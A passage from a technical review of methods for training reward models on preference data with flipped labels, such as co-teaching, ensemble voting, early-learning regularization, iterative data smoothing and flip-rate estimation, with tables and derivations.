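3. Update each model on the other's selection.

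Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B for both models and trained them for two epochs on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Skywork-Reward. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels at random. They dropped 20% of each batch at the two lower noise levels and 30% at the highest.

If a developer follows these steps literally, sorting the pairs makes the filter less effective. Each batch from a sorted list contains pairs of similar difficulty, and the filter drops the same share of every batch. It therefore removes 30% of the easiest pairs, nearly all of them correctly labelled, and keeps 70% of the hardest, which include most of the flips. The problem is largely absent in the first epoch because an untrained reward model's scores put the pairs in a nearly arbitrary order. In the second epoch, selecting from a larger pool that covers the full range of margins would be safer.

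The table gives RewardBench scores after training on HH-RLHF. It includes versions of CRM with one part removed, and a version in which each model trains on the data it selected itself.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| Self-selection | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| Ordering without filtering | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
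| Exchange without ordering | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full CRM | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

Exchange without ordering is the variant closest to the original co-teaching. With 40% of preference labels flipped, it scores only 0.75 points higher than ordering without filtering. That gap could be chance, because the two peer models from a single CRM run on unflipped data differed by 1.21 points (76.42 and 77.63).

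Self-selection scored 2.2 to 3.9 points below ordering without filtering, depending on the flip rate. Assuming the self-selecting version kept the ordering, letting a model filter its own data lowered its score, while filtering with a peer's selection raised it by about three points. Whether dropping high-loss pairs helps therefore depends on which model computes the loss. Tests of filtering also need ordering without filtering as a control, because self-selection scored 3.1 points above the standard model at 40% flips, which could be mistaken for a benefit of filtering.

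### How much of the gain comes from handling flips

CRM's lead over the standard model on RewardBench shrinks from 11.1 points with no added flips to 10.4 with 20% and 9.9 with 40%. If its main benefit were resistance to flipped labels, the lead should grow with the flip rate. CRM may be removing errors that HH-RLHF already contained, or it may help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

The results on Skywork-Reward are better evidence that CRM resists flipped labels. As the flip rate rose, the standard model's RewardBench score fell from 83.9 to 69.4 and then to 60.6, while CRM's fell from 86.2 to 78.8 and then to 69.4. CRM's lead grew from 2.3 points to about nine at both higher flip rates.

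The lead of 9.9 points on HH-RLHF is also the largest of several estimates. With the same 40% of labels flipped, CRM led by 3.5 and 4.0 points on the two parts of RMB (another benchmark for reward models), 1.3 on RM-Bench, and 1.1 on HH-RLHF's own test comparisons. Within RewardBench, the improvement came mainly from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.2%, while accuracy on deliberately difficult chat comparisons fell from 44.1% to 34.9%.

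An equal average of the four RewardBench categories gives 68.8 for CRM and 67.3 for the standard model. No single weighting of the categories reproduces both published totals. The standard model's category scores after training on UltraFeedback with 40% flips are also identical to those after training on HH-RLHF with no flips, which is almost certainly a copying error. These problems make the size of CRM's advantage uncertain, though it led on all of these test sets.

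Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the trained models could detect flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, they took the 40% of pairs with the highest losses and counted how many had flipped labels. The share was 83% for CRM, 78% for the standard model and 40% for a random selection. Out of 100 pairs, CRM would find about 33 of the 40 flips and the standard model about 31. After two epochs, the standard model still had higher losses on most of the flipped pairs than on most of the correct ones, so it had not memorized the flipped pairs thoroughly.

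This small difference in detection is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference in score by itself. A developer who only wants a list of suspect pairs may do nearly as well with one ordinary model.

CRM's resource use is easiest to judge by comparing it with that of a larger single model. The table compares Qwen models, with resource use shown relative to one three-billion-parameter model.

| Setup | RewardBench | Training compute | Memory | Training time |
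|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 3B model | 69.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One 7B model | 72.96 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Two 3B models with CRM | 77.22 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

Two small models used 12% more compute than the large one but less memory and time, because dropped pairs need no backward pass. After training, the developer keeps only the model that does better on held-out data, so the reward model needs no more resources to run than any other 3B model.

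The same exchange works with DPO, where each policy uses DPO margins to select pairs for the other. With 40% of labels flipped, the two policies won 43% and 47% of summarization comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 29% for ordinary DPO.

### Three reward models in robot control

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward models in a cycle. The first selects pairs for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each selects the 60% of a batch with the lowest losses, whatever the flip rate. TREND builds on PEBBLE, the robot-learning algorithm that RIME also extends. The PEBBLE baseline already trained three reward models and averaged their scores, so TREND needed no extra models.

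TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The robot's policy first learns to imitate them, and they then make up between a quarter and a half of its training data. Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three simulated tasks, using one demonstration for pressing a button, two for opening a drawer and three for hammering a nail. A script compared clips of the robot's behaviour by their true reward, and the researchers then reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the resulting labels at random.

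With 40% of labels flipped, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on all three tasks. PEBBLE and RIME did much worse, even with the same demonstrations. On the button task, PEBBLE failed completely at this flip rate. Adding the exchange raised its success rate to about 40%, and then adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. More than half of the final success rate therefore depended on the demonstration. Training a language reward model on a fixed set of comparisons has no direct equivalent of this demonstration.

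On the hammer task, Huang and colleagues found that self-selection did worse than the exchange but better than PEBBLE, which doesn't filter. In CRM's experiments, however, self-selection did worse than ordering without filtering. The scripted answers in the hammer task may explain the difference, because they include no random choices between similar clips.

When 40% of all labels on the hammer task were flipped, about 80% of the labels TREND selected were correct. Out of 100 labels, it would keep 48 correct and 12 flipped ones, and drop 12 correct and 28 flipped ones.

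TREND also worked on one of three tasks when the label errors were not random. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, compared the clips for the drawer task, and 36.4% of its labels were wrong. TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for a method that used the same labels and one demonstration but no filtering. On the other two tasks, up to half of the model's labels were wrong, and TREND did poorly there too.

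### Voting instead of exchanging

Researchers can also use several models to check the labels before the final training run. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten reward models from Llama 2 7B on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, each in a different random order. The ten models' average margin was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though all ten had trained on those labels.

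To check the vote, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the original ones on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In one pair with a strongly negative margin, somebody asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the original label marks "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of advice.

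They then divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on validation data, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth made that data about as useful as normal data. When training on the whole dataset, they reversed the labels in only the lowest tenth.

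Worse-than-chance accuracy alone does not prove that those labels are errors. The vote picks out labels that contradict the majority pattern, so a model trained only on them will contradict validation labels that follow that pattern. The agreement with GPT-4 is more independent evidence, although GPT-4 and the reward models may both rate longer answers higher.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) track the effect of reversing labels over a longer run in a published follow-up, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. The standard model's accuracy peaked at about 4,500 updates and then fell clearly, even on validation pairs labelled by GPT-4. An epoch took about 5,000 updates, so most of the decline came during the second pass over the data. When the labels of the lowest tenth were reversed, accuracy stayed stable.

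This is the most direct evidence so far that suspect labels cause part of the second-epoch decline. It also qualifies the earlier conclusion that cleaning the labels may not make a second epoch safe. But the reversal does not isolate the effect of errors, because it also removes genuine minority choices and makes the dataset easier to fit.

The benefit to the final chatbot depended on the type of prompt. On 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the chatbot trained with reversed labels won 66 comparisons against the standard one and lost 10. On 100 ordinary requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20.

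Unlike an exchange between two models, voting averages out random differences between training runs. But it requires ten full training runs before the final one, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Voting also decides on each label only once, whereas co-teaching can drop a pair in one epoch and bring it back in the next. Neither method can correct a mistake that all the models share.

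### Peers that start from the same pretrained model

Han and colleagues gave each network its own random starting weights, but two reward models fine-tuned from the same language model initially differ only in the new layer that produces the score, and in the small added matrices if they use LoRA. In co-teaching they also process the same batches in the same order. *Co-learning* (2021) notes that random starting weights provide only limited variety when the architecture is the same, so even networks trained from scratch may be too similar.

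The ten-model vote gives some idea of how similar such models are. For the pair about studying for a test, the margins averaged −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so practically every model would contradict the label. For another pair, the average was 9.16 and the standard deviation 0.99. Models that differ only in the order of their training data agree on clear-cut pairs. They can disagree on which response is better when the average margin is close to zero, but flipped labels are hard to detect in such pairs.

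CRM's results suggest that its two peers nevertheless differed in a useful way. If they had always selected the same pairs, exchanging selections would have been identical to self-selection, but with 40% of labels flipped, exchanging scored 74.36 and self-selection scored 67.56. Random variation between runs could explain this difference only if it were much larger than the gap between the two peers.

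Peers also become more alike during training. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits with co-teaching and found that their predictions gradually converged, until co-teaching worked like self-selection. *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022) also found that the networks' predictions grew more similar as their accuracy rose. Reward models have less time to converge in one or two epochs, but they start out much more alike.

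Yu and colleagues propose Co-teaching+, which discards every example on which the two networks predict the same class. Each network then selects small-loss examples for the other from those that remain. This keeps the networks from becoming too similar, but it works poorly with two labels. Two reward models disagree about a pair when their margins have opposite signs, so exactly one of them agrees with the label. In the batch of ten, they disagree only on pairs 7 and 8. If each model passes the lower-loss pair to the other, A trains only on pair 7 and B only on the flipped pair 8. In a larger dataset, most disagreements would involve close pairs, and the models would lose the many easy pairs from which they learn the general pattern.

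Using two different language models is another way to make the peers differ. Zhang and colleagues report that mixed pairs of base models also outperformed standard reward models. In an earlier application to dialogue, *Learning a Matching Model with Co-teaching for Multi-turn Response Selection* (2019) found that co-teaching improved both models when they had different architectures. But this pairing worked no better than starting both models from the same network, and the stronger model sometimes got worse. Shuffling the data differently for each model, as TREND does, takes fewer resources.

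A developer can check whether the exchange has any effect by measuring how much the two selections overlap. In the batch of ten, the models share six of their seven selected pairs, while two random selections of seven would share 4.9 on average. If the overlap approaches 100%, the second model adds computation and little else. If the developer deliberately flips some labels, they can also measure what share of the flipped pairs selected by one model the other model drops. A low share would mean that the models make the same mistakes.

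### Choosing the share to keep

Co-teaching requires deciding how many pairs to drop. Han and colleagues assumed they knew the noise rate, then tested the effect of wrong estimates. On handwritten digits with 20% of labels wrong, dropping 10% of each batch gave 94.9% accuracy, dropping 20% gave 97.3% and dropping 30% gave 99.4%. With 50% wrong, dropping 62.5% instead of 50% raised accuracy from 91.3% to 98.6%, but dropping 75% lowered it to 79.4%. Yu and colleagues also favour dropping more than the estimated noise rate when the estimate is unreliable. For real datasets, their schedule gradually raises the dropped share to twice the estimate.

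This advice doesn't carry over well to comparisons. The table shows how CRM's RewardBench score varied with the share of HH-RLHF pairs that CRM dropped during training.

| Share dropped | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.22 | 77.08 | 69.76 |
| 20% | 77.63 | 76.19 | 73.61 |
| 30% | 75.33 | 77.17 | 74.36 |
| 40% | 76.09 | 71.52 | 69.79 |

With 40% of labels flipped, dropping 40% of the pairs scored 4.6 points lower than dropping 30%. With 20% flipped, dropping 40% was also clearly too much. A handwritten digit that is hard to classify is often similar to thousands of others, so dropping it does little harm. High-loss preference pairs include many near-ties and exceptions to the general pattern, and the reward model needs some of these to learn when a shorter answer or a refusal is better.

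Two of the three shares that Zhang and colleagues used for their main results are also the best in this table. If they chose those shares by RewardBench score, part of CRM's lead comes from tuning on the test set.

When the flip rate is unknown, they suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data, which would be about 8,000 of the 161,000 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. But 400 pairs would be enough to estimate a single rate near 20% with a standard error of two percentage points. The larger problem is that random variation in choices also makes the new labels differ from the old ones, so a developer who took the rate of disagreement as the flip rate would drop far too much data.

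It is safer to try two or three shares in short runs and compare them on a small set of carefully checked pairs. If that isn't possible, 20% is a reasonable starting point for data like HH-RLHF, because it came within one point of the best score at all three flip rates.

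## Holding a reward model to what it learned early

Early-learning regularization adds a term to the loss that counteracts a label when the label contradicts the model's earlier predictions. It keeps every pair and can work with one model, whereas co-teaching needs a second model to choose which pairs look wrong and should be dropped.

### The running target and the penalty

Liu and colleagues give each training example a target t, with one entry per class. Whenever the network visits the example, it computes its class probabilities p and updates the target:

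t ← βt + (1 − β)p.

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the target a longer memory. The loss for the example is

−log p(recorded label) + λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩),

where ⟨p, t⟩ multiplies prediction and target class by class and adds up the results. The sum is large when the network puts its probability on the class that the target favours. Minimizing the second term therefore holds the network to its earlier predictions, and λ sets how strongly.

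Without the penalty, correctly labelled examples lose their influence once the network predicts them well, and the wrong labels come to dominate training. The penalty maintains the influence of examples whose label agrees with the target and counteracts the label where the two disagree. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise spread over all classes, it raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%. When the errors depended on the class, which is closer to the two-label case, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1%.

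The method needs both the averaging and the penalty. With 60% noise, Liu and colleagues got 86% accuracy with an averaged target but only 38% with the current prediction as the target. An unaveraged target moves as soon as the network starts to fit a wrong label, and the penalty then reinforces the mistake. Averaging without the penalty also failed, because the targets eventually fitted the wrong labels.

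### The penalty for a comparison

Let p = σ(m) be the probability that a reward model gives to the recorded label, and let t be the running average of that probability. The opposite label has probability 1 − p and target 1 − t, so

1 − ⟨p, t⟩ = 1 − pt − (1 − p)(1 − t) = p + t − 2pt.

The loss for a pair is −log p + λ log(p + t − 2pt). Since p changes with the margin at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient with respect to the margin is

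−(1 − p) + λ(1 − 2t) · p(1 − p) / (p + t − 2pt).

Training moves the margin against the gradient, so the margin rises when the gradient is negative. The first part of the gradient always raises the margin, which fits the recorded label. The second part raises the margin if the target is above one half and lowers it if the target is below.

Suppose a label is flipped, and the model's probability for that label and the target are both 0.2. The ordinary loss contributes −0.8 to the gradient. The penalty contributes 0.6 × 0.16 / 0.32 = +0.3, multiplied by its weight, which gives +0.9 at a weight of 3. The total is +0.1, so the margin falls slightly and the model does not learn the flipped label. The table shows the other cases.

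| Recorded label | Early model | p and t | Ordinary loss | Penalty, weight 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | right | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Correct | wrong | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Correct | right | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Flipped | wrong | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

The second row could represent a pair where the annotator rightly preferred the shorter answer but the early model favours long ones. The arithmetic is the same as for the flipped label, so the model doesn't learn from this correction either. In the last row, the penalty makes the pull of a flipped label more than five times as strong.

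Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the early model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on a share a of pairs, and a share ε of labels is flipped independently of its mistakes. Among all pairs, a share εa have flipped labels that contradict the model, and a share (1 − ε)(1 − a) have correct labels that contradict it. The flipped labels are the majority of these only if a > 1 − ε, so the early model has to be right more often than the labels are. The digit classifier described earlier easily met this condition, with about 96% accuracy at its early peak and 20% of the labels wrong. At the same noise rate, a reward model that is right on 70% of pairs would contradict 24 correct labels for every 14 flipped ones.

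Checking the same condition doesn't require clean labels. If two labellers err independently at rate ε, they agree on (1 − ε)² + ε² of pairs. A model that is right more often than they are will agree with the recorded labels more often than the labellers agree with each other. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with labellers whose data they weren't trained on three percentage points less often than its labellers agreed with one another. So those reward models were probably no more reliable than a single labeller on the average pair.

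The penalty can still help on pairs where the model is confident, because it overrides only some of the labels that the model contradicts. At a weight of 3, with the target equal to the prediction, the penalty outweighs the label only when p, the probability the model gives to the labeled preference, is below 0.25, a margin below −1.1. At a weight of 7, the limit is a margin of −0.34. At a weight of 1, the penalty slows the learning of a contradicted label but never stops it.

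A more familiar way to hold a model to a target is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a comparison, the gradient of that penalty is λ(p − t), which is zero when the prediction equals the target, so in the example it would leave the pull of −0.8 unchanged. With a weight of 3 and the target held at 0.2, the model would move to p = 0.4, and a running target would then rise toward it. In Liu and colleagues' tests of this penalty on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, larger weights delayed memorization but did not prevent it.

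### Growing margins

Early-learning regularization pushes the predicted probability p towards 0 or 1, not towards the target's value. If the target is 0.6, the penalty keeps falling until p reaches 1. This suits image classification, where the true class should get all the probability. But in many preference comparisons the two responses are almost equally good, so p should stay closer to 0.5.

Careful labellers split 62 to 38 on pairs with a true margin of 0.5. At that margin, the two labels' pulls in the ordinary loss cancel out on average. With a weight of 3 and a target that matches the prediction, the penalty adds a push of 0.36 towards a larger margin. As the target follows the prediction upwards, the push grows towards 1.5. The ordinary loss can't stop this growth if the penalty's weight is 1 or more, and Liu and colleagues used weights of 1, 3 and 7.

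The penalty also gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks confidently. At p = t = 0.8 it raises the pull of a label from 0.2 to 1.1, while at p = t = 0.5 it adds nothing. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models mostly memorize clear-cut pairs, and they think this probably makes the models less robust. They suggest designing losses that favour pairs with small margins, which is the opposite of what this penalty does.

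Freezing the target limits the problem. With the target fixed at 0.2 and a weight of 3, the probability p of a contradicted label settles at 1/6, or a margin of −1.6, instead of falling further. When the frozen target agrees with the label, both parts of the gradient shrink as p approaches 1, as in ordinary training.

### Finding a target in a single pass

A running average needs repeated visits to the same pair, but one-epoch training visits each pair only once. Liu and colleagues also start every target at zero, so the penalty is weak at first. If the prediction in the flipped-label example stays at 0.2, with β = 0.7 and a weight of 3, the penalty offsets 14% of the label's pull on the first visit and does not outweigh it until the tenth. With β = 0.9, outweighing it takes 31 visits.

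A shorter memory helps, and it may also suit pretrained models. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tested the penalty on a pretrained image network and got the best results with β between 0.3 and 0.5 and weights between 3 and 5. At a weight of 3, the penalty in the example would then outweigh the ordinary loss after three to five visits. The results depended strongly on both settings, although Liu and colleagues had found that the settings mattered little in networks trained from scratch.

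One of the original experiments made little more than one pass over its training data. Clothing1M contains a million shopping photographs, an estimated 38.5% of them mislabeled. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on it for ten "epochs" of 2,000 batches with 64 images each, or about 1.3 visits per image. Accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. But the penalty is weak after so few visits, and the figure for ordinary training comes from another paper. Other differences, such as the class-balanced batches, may explain part of the gain.

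Rescaling the target so that its entries sum to one would give the penalty full strength the first time the model trains on an example. But the target would then equal the model's current prediction, and the model would amplify or suppress labels based on that prediction. This risks the same confirmation bias as self-selection. A developer who wants a better target can choose from three substitutes.

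A teacher with averaged weights is a second copy of the model whose parameters are a running average of the first copy's. It can score a pair before either copy has trained on it, so it can provide a target the first time the pair appears in training. It requires an extra forward pass for every pair and, unless the model uses LoRA, memory for a second set of weights. When Liu and colleagues computed their targets with averaged weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.8% to 92.1% at 40% noise and from 72.5% to 76.5% at 80%.

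The length of the average has to be chosen carefully. Their setting of 0.997 averages over roughly 330 updates, a large part of the 780 or so in a single pass over 100,000 comparisons. *I-SDPO* (2026), which uses such a teacher to train a language model's policy, describes a trade-off between a teacher that follows the model too closely to stay independent of it and one that follows so slowly that it goes out of date. Changing the length does not remove the teacher's systematic errors.

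Using an earlier checkpoint is simpler. The developer saves the model during or after the first pass, scores all pairs with it once, and uses those scores as fixed targets in a second pass. The checkpoint has already trained on some or all of the pairs, so its scores may partly reflect their labels. The split-data method described earlier avoids this problem.

The remaining option is to soften the labels between passes over the data by replacing each hard label with a probability. This is the only substitute that has been used in reward models. *Command A* trains on soft labels that come partly from an ensemble of other reward models. Its final model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, but no comparison isolates the effect of the soft labels. Iterative data smoothing takes the probabilities from the reward model being trained.

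### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, try to explain why reward models get worse after one epoch. They use a simplified example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The first has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison. Whichever response wins, training to convergence widens the gap between the two scores without limit, so in 27% of cases the third response ends up rated infinitely better than the first.

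No labels in this example are flipped, yet one chance choice about a rarely compared response is enough to cause severe overfitting. This supports the earlier conclusion that flipped labels are not the main cause. In real preference data, nearly every response appears in only a few comparisons, so the equivalent of the third response is probably a pair with unusual features.

The example also shows why very short training works. After one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. On average, the first response wins about 731 comparisons against the second and loses about 269, a difference of 462. The third response is compared only once, so its difference is either 1 or -1. The first response therefore ranks highest regardless of the result of that single comparison.

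The algorithm tries to keep this protection over many epochs:

1. Start with a label y = 1 for the recorded choice in every pair.
2. Train the reward model for an epoch on the current labels.
3. Compute the model's probability p for each recorded choice and replace y with (1 − β)y + βp.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Here a higher β makes the labels change faster, and Zhu and colleagues used 0.7 for language models. If the model gives a flipped label a probability of 0.2 after the first epoch, the label drops from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the prediction stays the same, the next update lowers the label to 0.27. The gradient on the margin has magnitude y − p, so it shrinks from 0.8 to 0.24 and then to 0.07. A correct label drops just as fast if the model gives it the same low probability.

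Training on softened labels resembles the Kullback–Leibler penalty that failed on images. With the penalty, however, the recorded label keeps a fixed share of the influence, and the model can keep fitting it indefinitely. Iterative data smoothing cuts that share by 70% after every epoch.

It also distorts the margins of close comparisons less than early-learning regularization does. If labellers split 62 to 38 and the model has learned that split, the softened labels still average 62%, so the method doesn't push the margin beyond 0.5. But random flips shrink margins, and the method doesn't correct this because it preserves the recorded split.

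Zhu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF with reward models of 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters. They replaced the human labels with random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, using the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing it fell steadily until training converged. They present these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

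They then trained a chatbot against the best checkpoint from each method. With the ordinary reward model, the chatbot's true reward began to fall after a few thousand steps, while with the smoothed one it kept rising. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training did not lower test accuracy much. The two reward models had similar losses and accuracies, but the policies trained against them still differed clearly in true reward.

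The labels in these experiments contained chance choices but no flips, so the experiments show that the method resists overfitting in general but don't show how it handles wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of every epoch, because a bad set of softened labels could damage the model. Part of the steady improvement may come from this step, which ordinary training could also use.

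Training for too long could also erase what the model has learned. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, their algorithm settles only when all responses have the same score. The proof assumes that all comparisons between the same two responses share a single label. If each comparison keeps its own label, as in the algorithm they list, labels and predictions can agree at any probability between 50% and the proportion recorded in the data, so the score differences shrink without disappearing. A second version of the algorithm, which weights each pair by the model's confidence in its label, can settle at the true rewards, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments and overfitted.

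### Does the general pattern come first?

All these methods assume that a model learns the general pattern before it learns individual wrong labels. The evidence for this is strong for image networks trained from scratch. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several kinds of network on four image datasets and randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels. Test accuracy rose to an early peak and then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. A simple classifier applied to the networks' hidden layers usually lost less accuracy after the peak than the networks themselves did, so a network that has memorized wrong labels still retains some of its early learning.

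Small language models can also learn the correct pattern before they memorize wrong answers. In the addition experiment by Du and colleagues, described earlier, a target frozen just before memorization began would have been almost perfect. The same order appeared in a second task, where a model had to combine two facts to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Results were similar when 2%, 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong.

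These conditions are easier than those in preference data. Every wrong sum differed from the correct one in all four digits, so the errors followed no pattern that a model could learn early. The clean task also had a rule that the model could master completely. Du and colleagues point out that some models do the reverse, memorizing their training data first and learning the general rule much later, which is called grokking.

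*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found the reverse order in its arithmetic experiments, where accuracy on wrong labels rose first. It also tested for this outside arithmetic by training a network on handwritten digits, using the whole dataset for every update. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first update. After the second, it matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones.

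The digit results are weaker evidence than they appear. A network that is right on 2.9% of images predicts a wrong digit for the other 97.1%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the network will match about 10.8% of them by chance, which is almost exactly the reported figure. After the second update, the chance level is about 6.0%, also close to the result. The arithmetic tasks have 113 possible answers, so chance cannot explain the reversal there. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* places the effect at the very start of training and predicts that it will weaken or disappear with small batches, because the push towards a particular wrong label is then not repeated in every update. Reward models train on small batches, so this reversal is a minor concern for them.

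The evidence that this would work for reward models is indirect. In the Collaborative Reward Modeling experiments, a standard model still had higher losses on most of the flipped pairs after two epochs, which suggests that its early predictions would have made usable targets. However, those flips were random. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a target from any stage of training will preserve their errors.

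No published experiment appears to have tested early-learning regularization on a reward model trained on comparisons. The closest studies use labels attached to single responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* compares several noisy-label methods on such data, but does not include early-learning regularization. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses single-response labels, because products can collect clicks and likes more easily than comparisons.

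A first test could flip 20% of the labels in a preference dataset, save a checkpoint after one epoch, and use its scores as frozen targets in a second epoch. The test would need to compare this with ordinary training for one and two epochs, and with a run that drops the pairs whose labels the checkpoint gives a probability below 0.25. At a weight of 3, the penalty stops the model from learning roughly those same labels, so it would have to work better than dropping the pairs to justify its extra settings.

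## Estimating how often and where labels are flipped

Small-loss selection, co-teaching and early-learning regularization all rely on a model's predictions for individual pairs early in training. Another approach is to estimate how often labellers err and build that rate into the loss. Classification researchers have several ways to estimate the rate, but it is harder to estimate for comparisons than for most image labels, because a moderate preference among labellers can mean either that the responses are close in quality or that one is clearly better and some labels are flipped.

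### How classification estimates the matrix

One method uses anchor points, which are examples that belong to a class with certainty. If a photograph certainly shows a cat, any other label it receives is an error. Suppose a network trained on noisy labels gives such a photograph an 80% chance of the label "cat", 15% of "dog" and 5% of "fox". Those three numbers are the cat row of the noise transition matrix.

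Researchers rarely know which examples are anchor points. *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the training data contain some. The researchers train a network on the noisy labels, pick the examples with the highest predicted probability for each class, and estimate the matrix from those predictions. They then train again with the matrix fixed as a final layer, which converts predictions of the clean class into predictions of the recorded class. Their labels apply to pairs of images, but record whether both images show the same class rather than which one is preferred.

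Pan and colleagues describe another method, which assumes that similar examples share the same true label. It uses disagreements between near neighbours to estimate how often labels are wrong. A third option is to have experts relabel a small sample and count how often each recorded label occurs with each expert label.

The first two methods usually assume that errors depend only on the true class. Wu and colleagues note that if the transition matrix can vary between examples, noisy labels alone cannot determine it without further assumptions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that estimating a transition matrix can be brittle in reward modelling for this reason.

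### Using a flip rate in the loss

As Nishimori and colleagues showed, errors that depend on the order of the responses reduce to a single flip rate ε. With that rate, the model's probability for the recorded label changes from σ(m) to

(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m),

where m is the margin. The training loss is minus the log of this probability.

The correction limits the influence of labels that disagree with the model's scores. At a flip rate of 20%, a pair with a margin of −3 has a gradient weight of 0.12, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary loss, and a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.035 instead of 0.047. If the model scores every pair three points apart in the right direction, the flipped fifth of the data has five times the total weight of the rest under the ordinary loss, but slightly less weight than the rest under the corrected loss.

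Since random flips shrink margins without reversing them, the correction may improve the predicted probabilities more than the ranking. Setting the rate too high is riskier than setting it too low. Suppose the true margin is 3 and the flip rate is 10%, so that the better response gets 86% of the labels. Assuming a rate of 5% gives a margin of 2.2, which is closer to the true margin than the 1.8 from the ordinary loss. But if the developer assumes 20%, the model can't predict that the better response gets more than 80% of the labels, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

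### Flip rate or reward scale

With a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 10%, the better response receives 68.5% of the labels. It would receive the same share with a margin of 0.776 and no flips, or with a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 26%. Collecting ten thousand labels for that pair would give a precise estimate of the share but would not show which explanation is right.

The table compares a model with a 10% flip rate to one that has no flips and multiplies every margin by 0.776. Across many pairs, the two explanations differ only where margins are large.

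| True margin | Labels for the better response, 10% flips | Same, no flips and smaller margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 98.0% |

As the margin between two responses grows, the share of labels favouring the better one approaches 100% if no labels are flipped, but levels off at 1 − ε, here 90%, if a fraction ε are flipped. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 200 labels at a margin of 3 and about 200,000 at a margin of 0.5.

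The table assumes that the relative sizes of the margins are known, but in practice they have to be estimated from responses that appear in several comparisons. Suppose A scores one point above B, and B one point above C. With 10% flips, the log odds in the recorded labels are 0.776 for A over B, 0.776 for B over C, and 1.416 for A over C. If no labels were flipped, the third value would equal the sum of the first two, which here is 1.552. Detecting this gap would take about 3,300 labels for each of the three pairs. If A scored three points above B, and B three points above C, about 50 labels per pair would be enough. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a reward model can separate the scale of the margins from flips only through the way its scores generalize across pairs.

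Even a gap of this kind does not prove that labels are flipped. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies labellers who notice some differences more easily than others. In its model, the log odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the true difference in reward, β measures how well labellers notice it, and η is a preference for one response for other reasons, such as its format. The labels determine only this sum, not the separate terms. If a fluent answer contains a serious but subtle error, labellers may split almost evenly even though the true difference is large.

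Variation in β from pair to pair also makes the log odds inconsistent across triples. Xing found this inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The inconsistency was small, but larger than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008). It could come from flips, uneven attention, or the pooling of different prompts and voters.

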